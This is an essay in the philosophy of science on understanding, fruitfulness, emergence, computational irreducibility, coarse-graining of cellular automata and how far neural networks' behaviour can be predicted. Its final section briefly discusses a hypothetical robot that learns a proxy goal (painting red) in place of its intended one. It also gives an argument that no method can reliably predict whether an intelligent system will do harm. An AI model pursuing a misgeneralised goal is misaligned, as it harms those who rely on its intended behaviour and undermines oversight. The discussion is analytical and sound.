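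In 1928 two physicists, one of them Charles Galton Darwin, solved Paul Dirac's new equation for the electron in a hydrogen atom. Their result matched Sommerfeld's formula exactly, according to *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld* (2025). Yet in the new theory electrons don't follow definite orbits, and the splitting of the energy levels depends partly on the electron's spin, which Sommerfeld knew nothing about.

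McMullin thought Bohr's model of the atom was fertile because it simplified the truth, and physicists could improve it by removing the simplifications. Orbits under an inverse-square force are usually ellipses, for example, so it was natural to replace Bohr's circles. Schindler finds little sign of this in the history. Sommerfeld kept the circles and even considered them the most likely orbits. He and Bohr turned to ellipses to account for the double lines in hydrogen's spectrum. When other physicists added spin in 1925, they pictured the electron as a rotating ball, whose surface would have had to move faster than light.

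Schindler compares this with a change that physicists disliked. It concerned *γ*, the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. If the molecules can move in *f* independent ways, the theory of the time gave

*γ* = (*f* + 2)/*f*

An oxygen molecule has two atoms. It can travel in three directions and rotate in two ways, and physicists thought it must also vibrate, which makes *f* equal to 6 and *γ* equal to 1.33. The measured value was 1.42. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed leaving out the vibration, which gives 1.40. James Clerk Maxwell objected that this made no physical sense, because the light from hot gases seemed to prove that their molecules vibrate.

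Boltzmann turned out to be right. Quantum mechanics later explained that these vibrations become important only at high temperatures. In both cases, physicists' sense of which changes were natural was a poor guide to the truth. They welcomed changes to a model whose orbits don't exist, and many resisted a correct change to a theory that was right about molecules.

Other false theories have been fruitful. Segall mentions alchemy, which occupied Newton for years and produced many interesting experiments. Segall still finds it plausible that a roughly true theory will usually be the better guide, but nobody can rerun history with a better theory to check.

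McMullin's supporters can say that Bohr's model was fertile because of the part that physicists later kept. Atoms have separate energy levels and give off light when they drop from one to another. This defense is probably correct, but it has the same weakness as the one people make for Copernicus. The model's fertility was evidence that something in it was right, but didn't show which part. In 1916 nobody could have known that the energy levels would survive and the orbits wouldn't.

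### Judging promise in advance

If we have to wait for results to know whether a way of thinking is fruitful, the test comes too late to help anyone decide what to work on. The stronger version of the view also has the strange consequence that whether Copernicus understood the solar system in 1543 depends on what Kepler did with his ideas some sixty years later.

The second problem is easier. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a person can likewise have an ability before anyone uses it. If understanding is the ability to go further, Copernicus had some in 1543, and Kepler's work is evidence of this.

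Kuhn struggled with the problem of choosing what to work on. An established theory has solved many problems and a new one has solved few, so it is hard to see why a sensible scientist would ever switch. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he said that those who switch early need faith. The philosopher Chris Haufe tries to do better in his book *Fruitfulness* (2024). He thinks scientists look for ideas that turn a whole family of problems into ones they can solve. One of his examples, as Schindler and Duerr (2025) recount in *Chris Haufe’s Fruitfulness*, is Newton's work on orbits. Under Newton's law of gravity, the distance *r* of an orbiting body from the sun is

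*r* = *p*/(1 + *e* cos *θ*)

where *θ* is the angle around the sun, *p* sets the size of the orbit and *e* sets its shape. Planets have an *e* of less than 1, which gives an ellipse. An *e* of 1 or more gives the open curve of a comet that passes once and never returns. Someone who had seen Newton's method work for planets therefore had good reason to expect that it would work for comets.

Haufe concludes that scientists care more about solvable problems than solved ones, and in places he denies that truth is the ideal that governs inquiry. In the review *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, Kuehn (2026) prefers a milder version, in which scientists want solvable problems because they hope to solve as many as possible in the end. Schindler and Duerr complain that Haufe never says what makes a problem solvable. He leaves it largely to the scientific community to decide which problems are alike. They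 also think he is wrong to dismiss a theory's early successes, because these give people some reason to expect more.

The milder version is more convincing. A community can agree that a family of problems is solvable and be wrong, as the alchemists were about turning lead into gold. We can say they were wrong only if "solvable" means that a solution would actually work.

Ivani (2018), in *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness*, suggests looking at a research programme's questions and its methods for generating hypotheses. She applies this to a leading school of evolutionary psychology, whose supporters point to a long list of discoveries about jealousy, divorce and much else. They usually start by asking what function a trait had for our ancestors. This assumes that the trait had one, but some traits are by-products, such as men's nipples, which exist because women need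 theirs. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd would ask instead which evolutionary factors might have played a role, which allows for both functions and by-products. Ivani concludes that the school is creative but less fruitful than it seems.

Anyone can make this kind of check before the results come in. But Ivani judges a hypothesis by whether researchers can test it and whether it has a good chance of being true. So she too values fruitfulness as a means to something else, as Nolan said people do.

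Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare the problem to health economics, where officials must decide which treatments to fund from a limited budget. The comparison helps separate the decision to fund an idea from the decision to credit its inventor with understanding, which are easy to confuse. A funder can reasonably back an idea that will probably fail if it is cheap to test and would be very valuable if it worked, even if she doesn't think its inventor understands anything yet.

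### Busy fields that go nowhere

Even after a field has produced results, they can be misleading, because a field can publish many papers without learning much. Anta calls this intellectual inflation, which he defines as a field's output growing considerably over some period while its theories do not improve and it accumulates no new predictions, explanations or solutions.

Anta's main example is the use of information theory in evolutionary biology, which he dates from 1961, when Motoo Kimura described natural selection as a process that accumulates genetic information. Anta found 848 publications from then until 2023 with at least ten citations each, and output rose until about 2016. But he argues that the successive theories mostly started from scratch, and that biologists using them in 2012 described evolution in nearly the same terms as Kimura. He also found no successful predictions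 that depended on the informational part of the theories.

For contrast, he looked at a branch of physics that studies gases and other systems while they are changing, by imagining a huge collection of copies of the system in different states. It had a similar number of publications, 755, but its concepts became more precise and it made successful predictions. One is an equation that Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997:

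⟨*e*^(−*W*/*kT*)⟩ = *e*^(−Δ*F*/*kT*)

*W* is the work it takes to force a small system from one state to another, such as pulling a folded molecule open, and the angle brackets mean an average over many attempts. Δ*F* is the least work the change could take on average, which is the work needed when the pull is infinitely slow. Physicists can therefore calculate Δ*F* by pulling the molecule open quickly many times. Later experiments supported this.

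Anta's evidence about biology is weaker than it looks in his graphs. He found the publications by searching for keywords such as "evolution", "information" and "theory", which could easily pick up unrelated work, and he judged fifty years of theorising largely from five quotations. He also accepts that the field gave biologists useful statistical tools, such as those for reconstructing family trees of species. He doesn't count these tools as progress in knowledge, but by Levin's standard they do count.

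Still, Anta is right that we shouldn't measure fruitfulness by activity. Papers, conferences and new hypotheses are easy to produce, and researchers have career reasons to produce them. A better measure is what people outside the field can now do that they couldn't before, which is also how some AI researchers want to judge interpretability. By that measure, Jarzynski's equation was fruitful because experimenters could use it, whatever they thought of imaginary copies.

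This measure can be unfair to slow work. Kontorovich, a mathematician, gives an extreme example in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a discussion recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians. For some 2,000 years, people wondered whether they could prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other four. The question must have seemed useless, and a funder who demanded practical results within a few centuries would have stopped supporting it, but it eventually led to the geometry that Einstein needed for general relativity.

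### Proofs that people have yet to absorb

Mathematics is a good test of the fourth view because proofs leave little room for the usual doubts. If a proof is correct, its theorem is true and no later experiment will overturn it. Mathematicians might therefore seem to be finished with a problem once they have proved the answer.

The geometer William Thurston disagreed. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that mathematicians succeed when they help people think about mathematics more clearly and effectively. He had learned this partly from a failure. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject, although Thurston thought there was more to discover. He had written up his results in a way that did little to help others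 learn how he thought, and many had concluded that he was finishing the subject off. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and the field grew.

Thurston's work on foliations was partly a failure by his own standard, even though he proved a great many theorems and every proof was correct.

AI systems have made this difference more important. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If 100 points form a 10-by-10 grid with neighbours one unit apart, 180 pairs are exactly that distance apart. Other arrangements have more such pairs. Erdős thought that even the best arrangement of *n* points would have only slightly more than *n* such pairs. For any exponent *c* above 1, the number of pairs would be less than *n*ᶜ once *n* was large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed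 this limit.

Kontorovich told the congress audience that, about a week later, people used ideas from the model's solution to settle the sum-product problem, which concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, starting from 1, have only 19 different products but 55 different sums. Mathematicians had expected that in any large set, either the sums or the products would be nearly as numerous as the pairs, but this turned out to be false.

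The first proof did very well on the fourth view's test, because people took an idea from it and used it on a problem that had seemed unrelated. Kontorovich enjoyed this part of the story most, and hopes that people will learn a great deal of mathematics from AI systems in the same way. He doesn't think theorems have any value in themselves.

Correct proofs don't always get this treatment. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked extensively with AI systems, distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Digesting a proof means making sense of it in human terms and judging how interesting it is. Computers can now do much of the generating and verifying, so we can be certain a proof is correct long before anyone digests it. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the same audience that he already gets more AI-written material than he is willing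 to check.

Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Vakil agreed, and said mathematicians had always valued human understanding but had used other things as stand-ins for it.

His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Almost nothing practical depends on this. But people who tried to prove it had to work with larger systems of numbers, and found that in some of them a number can break down into primes in more than one way. If we allow √−5, then 6 is 2 × 3 but also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. Mathematicians built a large part of modern number theory to deal with this. If someone had told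 them in 1800 that Fermat was right, they would have had much less reason to develop it.

But it matters who benefits. If an AI system had also taken the step from distances to sums and products, the first proof would have been just as fruitful, but people might have understood neither result. Someone who thinks understanding consists in fruitfulness would then have to say either that the AI system understood the results or that something was missing. Thurston's standard gives a clearer answer because it depends on what people can now think and do. A mathematician can check every line of a proof and still be unable to say which idea makes it work or where else she might use it.

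## Why knowing every part need not bring prediction

By the late 1920s, physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current through some very cold metals without any resistance, but they took another 30 years to explain it. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, used this delay to argue against the idea that working out what the whole will do is routine once scientists know the laws of the parts.

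Anderson was a reductionist, and assumed that minds and bodies obey the same basic laws as everything else. He only denied that reducing everything to simple laws gives us "the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe."

As a student, Philip Anderson was puzzled by ammonia. Chemists draw its molecule as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base, which makes one end negative and the other positive. But the laws of physics don't favour either direction, and his professor had proved that nothing in an unchanging state can be lopsided. The nitrogen in fact slips through the hydrogens and back, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average neither end is more negative than the other. Larger molecules don't do this. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the ones that living things make all twist in the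 same direction and never flip. The laws are just as symmetrical for sugar as for ammonia, but someone who relied on that symmetry would wrongly predict that sugar has no fixed twist.

Anderson thought that large systems, such as superconductors, often settle into states that are less symmetrical than the laws governing them, and that these states are very hard to guess from the laws alone. He called the relationship between a system and its parts "intellectually a one-way street", because breaking a system down into its parts can be fruitful but working out the system from its parts is nearly impossible.

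A reductionist can reply that physicists did eventually get from the laws to superconductivity. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it by showing how electrons in a cold metal form pairs. Until then, physicists had the laws of the parts but no reduction of superconductivity, if a reduction is an account of how the parts produce the behaviour. So Anderson's example is good evidence that knowing the laws isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that someone with a complete reduction might still be unable to predict. To show that, we need systems whose parts and interactions we know completely.

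### Errors that double

One such system is a single line of arithmetic. Biologists use the logistic map as a crude model of an animal population, where *x* is the population as a fraction of its maximum and *r* sets how fast it grows:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

Let *r* be 4. If we start at 0.2, the next four values are 0.64, 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82. If we start at 0.201, they are 0.64, 0.92, 0.30 and 0.84, which is nearly the same. But by the ninth step the first series has reached 0.96 and the second 0.45.

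In a chaotic system like this one, a small error grows on average by a constant factor at each step. If *δ* is the starting error and *λ* is the rate of growth, the error after *t* steps is about *δe*^(*λt*). A forecast stops being useful when this reaches *Δ*, the largest error we can tolerate. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* ≈ (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

For the logistic map at *r* = 4, *λ* is ln 2, so errors double at each step. If we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰ and tolerate an error of 0.1, the horizon is ln(10⁹)/ln 2, or about 30 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps.

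We can see where the doubling comes from by writing *x* as sin²*θ*. Then 4*x*(1 − *x*) is 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*), so each step just doubles the angle. This also gives a formula for any later value:

*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ*θ*₀)

So we can calculate the thousandth value without calculating the 999 before it, but only if we know the starting angle to about 300 decimal places. Chaos doesn't rule out a shortcut, although it can make one useless in practice.

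The weather is the standard example in nature. Meteorologists know how the atmosphere moves, but Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, says they can't forecast the weather with much confidence more than a few days ahead. He thinks we can predict a car's position in traffic for only about two minutes, partly because rain, sleepy drivers and children playing in the road affect the car but don't appear in the equations for its motion. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, like the weather, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow, so chaos doesn't prevent us from making accurate tide tables.

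With better thermometers, we could forecast the weather more accurately without learning anything new about how it works, so understanding doesn't seem to consist in making accurate long-range forecasts. Someone who knows the logistic map thoroughly can still predict how soon her forecasts will fail, and that from almost any starting value, a third of the numbers will be below 0.25 in the long run. Someone who thinks understanding consists in prediction can therefore accept chaos, as long as she doesn't insist on detailed forecasts of the distant future. Chaos is even less of a problem for the reductionist, because it doesn't reduce our knowledge of what the parts do.

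### Looking for shortcuts

Chaos limits prediction only if we are unsure how the system started. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are unpredictable even for someone who knows their starting state perfectly. He based this largely on elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that contain 0 or 1, and at each step every cell gets a new value that depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight new values as a binary number.

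Some of the rules have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours was 1. If we start with a single 1, the rows form nested triangles, and the number of 1s in row *n* is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of *n*. The binary form of 1,000,000 contains seven 1s, so row 1,000,000 contains 2⁷ = 128. Finding this by running the rule would take about a trillion cell updates.

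Nobody knows a shortcut like this for Rule 30. Its pattern has some regular stripes near the edges, but the column down the middle looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether it ever starts to repeat, which it hadn't done in the first billion steps. Another is whether finding the *n*th value always takes at least about *n* steps of work. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's page about the problem, all three were still open in October 2026.

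Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less work than it takes to carry out the process. He thought such processes were common in nature and that this was why scientists have so much trouble with complex systems.

The best-studied candidate is Rule 110. A 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same. These instructions produce small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. Matthew Cook arranged the collisions to carry out a calculation and proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can compute anything a computer can, given the right starting row. His later paper *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a procedure for translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row.

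We can predict what Rule 110 does to some starting rows without running it. For example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s forever. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that the only way to predict Rule 110 is to run it, because a universal system allows no shortcuts. But universality concerns only what some starting rows can do, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts for others.

*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains a stronger result, that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is "P-complete". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Some of these problems, which form the class NC, can be solved much faster by dividing the work among many processors, so that the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. For a million steps, the square of the logarithm (to base 2) is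 only about 400. Any problem in P can be translated into a P-complete one, so a method this fast for Rule 110 would give us one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different. If they are right, no practical amount of parallel hardware will make Rule 110 easy to predict in general. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that predicting lattice gases, which are models of fluids in which particles move and collide on a grid, is also P-complete.

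Even so, P-completeness doesn't rule out smaller savings, such as cutting the work to a tenth. The phrase "going through the steps" is also unclear, because a program could do nearly the same calculation in a slightly different form. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore proposed a stricter definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every method of finding its *n*th state has to produce intermediate results from which we could recover each earlier state with little extra work. They proved that no method of finding the *n*th state of such a process can be faster than the most efficient program that lists all the states in order. But when Zwirn (2023) reviewed the subject in *Explaining Emergence*, nobody had proved that Rule 110 meets this definition.

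Suppose that Rule 110 is irreducible, as seems likely. A student can learn its parts and their interactions in a minute, so her knowledge is complete as a reduction. But she can't predict what a complicated row will do, since running the rule doesn't count as a prediction. Cook clearly understood something about the colliding patterns that she doesn't, so understanding seems to require more than the reduction anyone gets from reading the rule's two instructions. It also doesn't seem to require predicting every cell, because then nobody could understand Rule 110, including Cook.

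### Questions with no general answer

For some questions about the future, there isn't even a slow method that always works. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a cellular automaton on an endless square grid. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. Many patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. But no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

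The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. People can build a working computer out of patterns in the Game of Life, and arrange for everything to die out if its program finishes.
2. So an algorithm that could predict the fate of every pattern could also tell us whether any given program will ever finish.
3. If there were such an algorithm, we could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever".
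4. Either answer would then be wrong, so there can be no such algorithm.

This applies to an endless grid and unlimited time. If we only want to know whether a pattern will be dead after 1,000 steps, we can run it and see. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, there are only 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, so every pattern must eventually repeat, and a patient enough computer would find out what happens to it. (It would need a lot of patience, since 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 10¹²⁰.)

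Undecidability gives anyone who uses prediction as a test of understanding a reason not to require a single method that covers every case. But scientists almost never have such a method anyway, and we don't usually say that a doctor fails to understand fevers because she can't explain some patients' cases.

### Weak emergence

In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a large-scale property as weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts, their interactions and the outside conditions, but can only be derived by simulation. This definition doesn't depend on who is looking, whereas the common practice of calling a property emergent when it surprises people does. Zwirn also defines emergence through computational irreducibility, for much the same reason.

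One of Zwirn's examples is Langton's ant, which moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps its path looks disordered. Then it starts repeating the same 104 steps for ever, building a straight diagonal road. Nobody would guess this from the instructions, and people know about it only because they ran the program.

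Weak emergence is compatible with reduction, because the ant's instructions determine everything it does. A strongly emergent property would involve new forces or powers that the parts and their interactions don't account for. Zwirn exaggerates slightly in saying that nobody believes in such properties any more, since some philosophers still do in the case of consciousness.

The definition is hard to apply because we can rarely prove that there is no shortcut. If someone found a formula for the middle column of Rule 30, we would learn that the column had never been weakly emergent. The definition also covers many things that nobody would call a pattern, such as the exact colours of all the squares after the ant's first 5,000 steps.

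A simulation of the ant also raises a problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation. A printout of the first 10,000 steps is a deduction of the start of the road from true general rules and the starting conditions, which is all their account requires. Yet someone could check every line and have no idea why there is a road. She would still learn from it that the ant moves two squares along the diagonal every 104 steps, and she could use this to work out where it will be after another billion steps without running the program any further.

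### Predictable at a larger scale

The road is predictable because we can ignore what the ant does within each cycle of 104 steps. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld and his colleague Navot Israeli looked for similar ways to ignore detail in Wolfram's 256 rules. In their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they argued that physicists rarely want to know about every particle, so the unpredictability of the details might not matter much.

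Their method, coarse-graining, starts by dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells. They then choose a projection *P*, which replaces each block by a single symbol and so throws information away. For example, *P* might turn three 1s into a 1 and any other block of three into a 0. The projection works if the coarse row follows a rule of its own. Let *f*ᴺ(*a*, *b*, *c*) be what the original rule makes of block *b* after *N* steps, when its neighbours are *a* and *c*. Then there must be a coarse rule *g* for which

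*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*, *b*, *c*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*), *P*(*c*))

for every possible *a*, *b* and *c*. In other words, running the original for *N* steps and then blurring it must give the same result as blurring it first and running the coarse rule for one step. The match has to be exact. With blocks of three, this means checking all 512 combinations of nine cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a projection that worked for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complicated. Rule 146 looks random in detail, but the projection that keeps only blocks of three 1s turns it into Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Long runs of 1s show why. Rule 146 gives a 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001 and a 0 for the rest, so the inside of a run stays 1 and the cell at each end becomes 0. Three 1s in a row can arise only from the middle of five, so no new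 runs of this length ever form. A run of 101 cells shrinks by two cells at each step and is down to a single cell after 50 steps, whatever surrounds it.

If we change one of the short patterns, whose details this projection discards, the change can spread through the row without limit. It never shows up in the coarse row, because it only replaces blocks with others that *P* treats as the same.

Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, where each 1 is a car that moves forward if the cell in front is empty. It has a projection that people might have chosen anyway, which counts the cars in each pair of cells as none, one or two. This gives a coarse rule that tracks the traffic jams.

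These successes are not decisive evidence about irreducible systems, because nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted Rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, but universality is not enough to meet Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. They could make Rule 110 predictable only in a trivial way. It never produces the sequence 01010, so a projection that detects only this sequence gives a row of 0s after the start. Their better example was a universal automaton with 14 symbols. When they chose convenient values for the unused parts of its rule, a coarse version with four symbols captured three kinds of lasting structure and stayed the same from one step to the next.

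Two years later, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tried to explain why the method worked so often. For blocks of four cells, a table of what each block becomes has 4,096 entries and takes 16,384 bits to write out, but a short program can generate it from the original 8-bit rule. The larger the blocks, the more repetitive the table is for its size, and the more regularities a projection can use. With blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules had a projection onto two symbols that worked, compared with about one in 16 million random rules with the same number of symbols. In experiments with random rules, the success rate approached 100% as the tables became more compressible, even when the researchers excluded the most trivial projections, though they had no proof that this always happens.

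The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and negatives. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain without looking complicated. The number of projections onto two symbols grows so fast with block size that Israeli and Goldenfeld could search them all only up to blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a method that abandons a projection as soon as it fails, and reached blocks of seven on a laptop. They found 56 new pairs in which one rule is a coarse version of another, but still found no coarse version of any of the 16 rules. A projection that works for these rules might exist for larger blocks, or there might be none.

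Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity. This weakens any argument that starts from irreducibility alone, including one that some critics make against interpretability. But a coarse rule is no help with questions that depend on the details it leaves out. If a row of Rule 110 is carrying out a long calculation, knowing that 01010 will never appear doesn't give us the calculation's result.

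So anyone who holds the prediction view has to specify which questions a person must be able to answer. Someone who can't predict a particular cell of Rule 146 a million steps ahead may still be able to predict, without running the rule, exactly when every long run of 1s will disappear.

Coarse-graining is also a reduction in Nagel's sense. The projection is the bridge law, and the coarse rule follows from it and the rule for the cells. The rule for the cells is enough to check a proposed projection, but it doesn't show which one to propose. For blocks of three cells, there are only 254 projections onto two symbols that don't give every block the same symbol, so Israeli and Goldenfeld could try them all, but the physicists who spent 30 years on superconductivity had no such list to work through.

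## How far learned models can be predicted without opening them

An engineer with a copy of a neural network is in much the same position as a student who has just learned Rule 110. She can look up every instruction and still not see what it will do. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, argued that studying the circuits of an advanced AI system wouldn't help her much. His reasoning had five steps:

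1. Large neural networks are more like living things than like software that a person designs, because a simple process builds them into something very complicated.
2. Ecosystems, brains and other living systems are computationally irreducible, so nobody can forecast them in detail with less work than letting them run.
3. They are irreducible because nobody can list in advance what will matter to them, their parts interact in many ways, and new situations keep arising. All of this will also be true of an advanced AI system and its surroundings.
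4. So the most efficient way to find out in detail what such a system will do is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.
5. Studying its circuits is therefore unlikely to give reliable predictions about new environments, at least in the time available.

Park thought that coarse models could make reliable predictions, but only about a few things. For example, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. If males were rare, parents of sons would have more grandchildren on average, so sons would become more common. This argument predicts an exact ratio, but biology has few predictions like it, and the argument can't be used to predict anything else about the animal.

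The second and third steps are analogies, not proofs, and even a true irreducibility result can still allow the kind of coarse description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata. Erik, a commenter on Park's post, similarly argued that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another commenter, Beth, thought the argument would also rule out the useful predictions we make about other people all the time from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, but his main doubt was whether researchers could read such goals from a brain or a network in a way that would still hold in unfamiliar surroundings.

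For AlphaZero, we don't even need to know roughly how it works. Chess ratings are based on past results, and a player rated *d* points above her opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a lead of 400 points, that is 0.91. The formula contains nothing about how either player thinks.

It does assume that both players are trying to win. In a contest essay on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze. Its designers think it wants to solve mazes, but when they let it out, it finds some red paint and starts painting the ground. If its "goal" only summarizes what it has done so far, we can't use that goal to predict what it will do with paint.

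Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that no method could reliably predict whether a highly intelligent system will do harm. Such a method would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could apply it to itself and know the result of its own deliberation in advance, which they think is impossible. But a method can predict that a system won't do harm without predicting exactly what it will decide. A cook who hasn't decided between pasta and ratatouille can still be sure that she won't decide to poison her guests. They are more careful about a related argument from the halting problem, which shows that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. As they point out, the same is true of whether a program works as a calculator, and people still make reliable calculators.

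So the important question is which coarse predictions about learned models people can actually make.

### Predicting the average error

The best-established ones are about a model's loss, its average error on text it hasn't seen. For a language model this is the forecaster's penalty from the weather example, −log *p* for each token, usually with natural logarithms. In research from 2017 and 2020, the loss fell along smooth curves as models and datasets grew. A common formula for these curves is

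*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. *A* and *B* set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast these penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

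In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs and got *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. The formula gives it a penalty of 0.05 for its size and 0.25 for its data, so its predicted loss is about 1.99. For roughly the same amount of computing, DeepMind could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would then be about 0.08 and 0.16, and the loss about 1.94, which is like guessing among 6.9 equally likely tokens instead of 7.3. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

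Adding parameters alone improves a model slowly. With these constants, halving the penalty for too few parameters takes nearly eight times as many. The constants are also less certain than they look. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024, they put *E* at about 1.82. The two fits give similar predictions for models like Chinchilla but differ more for much larger ones.

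By April 2026 the forecasts still depended on measurements of this kind. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the loss follows a predictable power law within a family of similar networks, but that nobody knows why. Nor can anyone reliably work out the exponents in advance from the data and the network's design. Engineers have to train small models, measure the constants and extrapolate. The makers of tide tables also had to start with measurements, taken from a gauge in the harbour, but they knew from astronomy which waves to look for.

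### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

No one can tell from a loss of 1.94 whether a model can add three-digit numbers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and listed many examples, including arithmetic. If abilities do emerge this way, testing small models won't reveal what a large one can do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A graph of whole-answer scores therefore stays near zero and then jumps, even though accuracy on single tokens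 improves steadily.

This explains how a jump can happen without any sudden change in the model. But someone who needs the sum to be right cares about the 35%, and forecasting it requires a smooth measure that tracks the ability before the ability appears. Researchers have had mixed success with this. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to bring an ability out early, and could then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have it. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

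A smooth measure of whether a model behaves well is even harder to find. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage* that no continuous, well-calibrated scale exists, and that researchers often rely on yes-or-no verdicts from another language model.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues are optimistic that a theory will eventually replace much of this extrapolation. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can see the data, the network and the training rule, and can measure anything they like during training. The theory they have in mind would resemble the physics of gases, predicting averages over many parameters and ignoring most of what individual parameters do.

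One of their examples is the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply the error curves upward when the parameters change. Suppose that along one direction the loss is ½*sx*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum and *s* is the sharpness. Training moves *x* downhill by the slope, *sx*, times a step size *η*. The new distance is therefore

(1 − *ηs*)*x*

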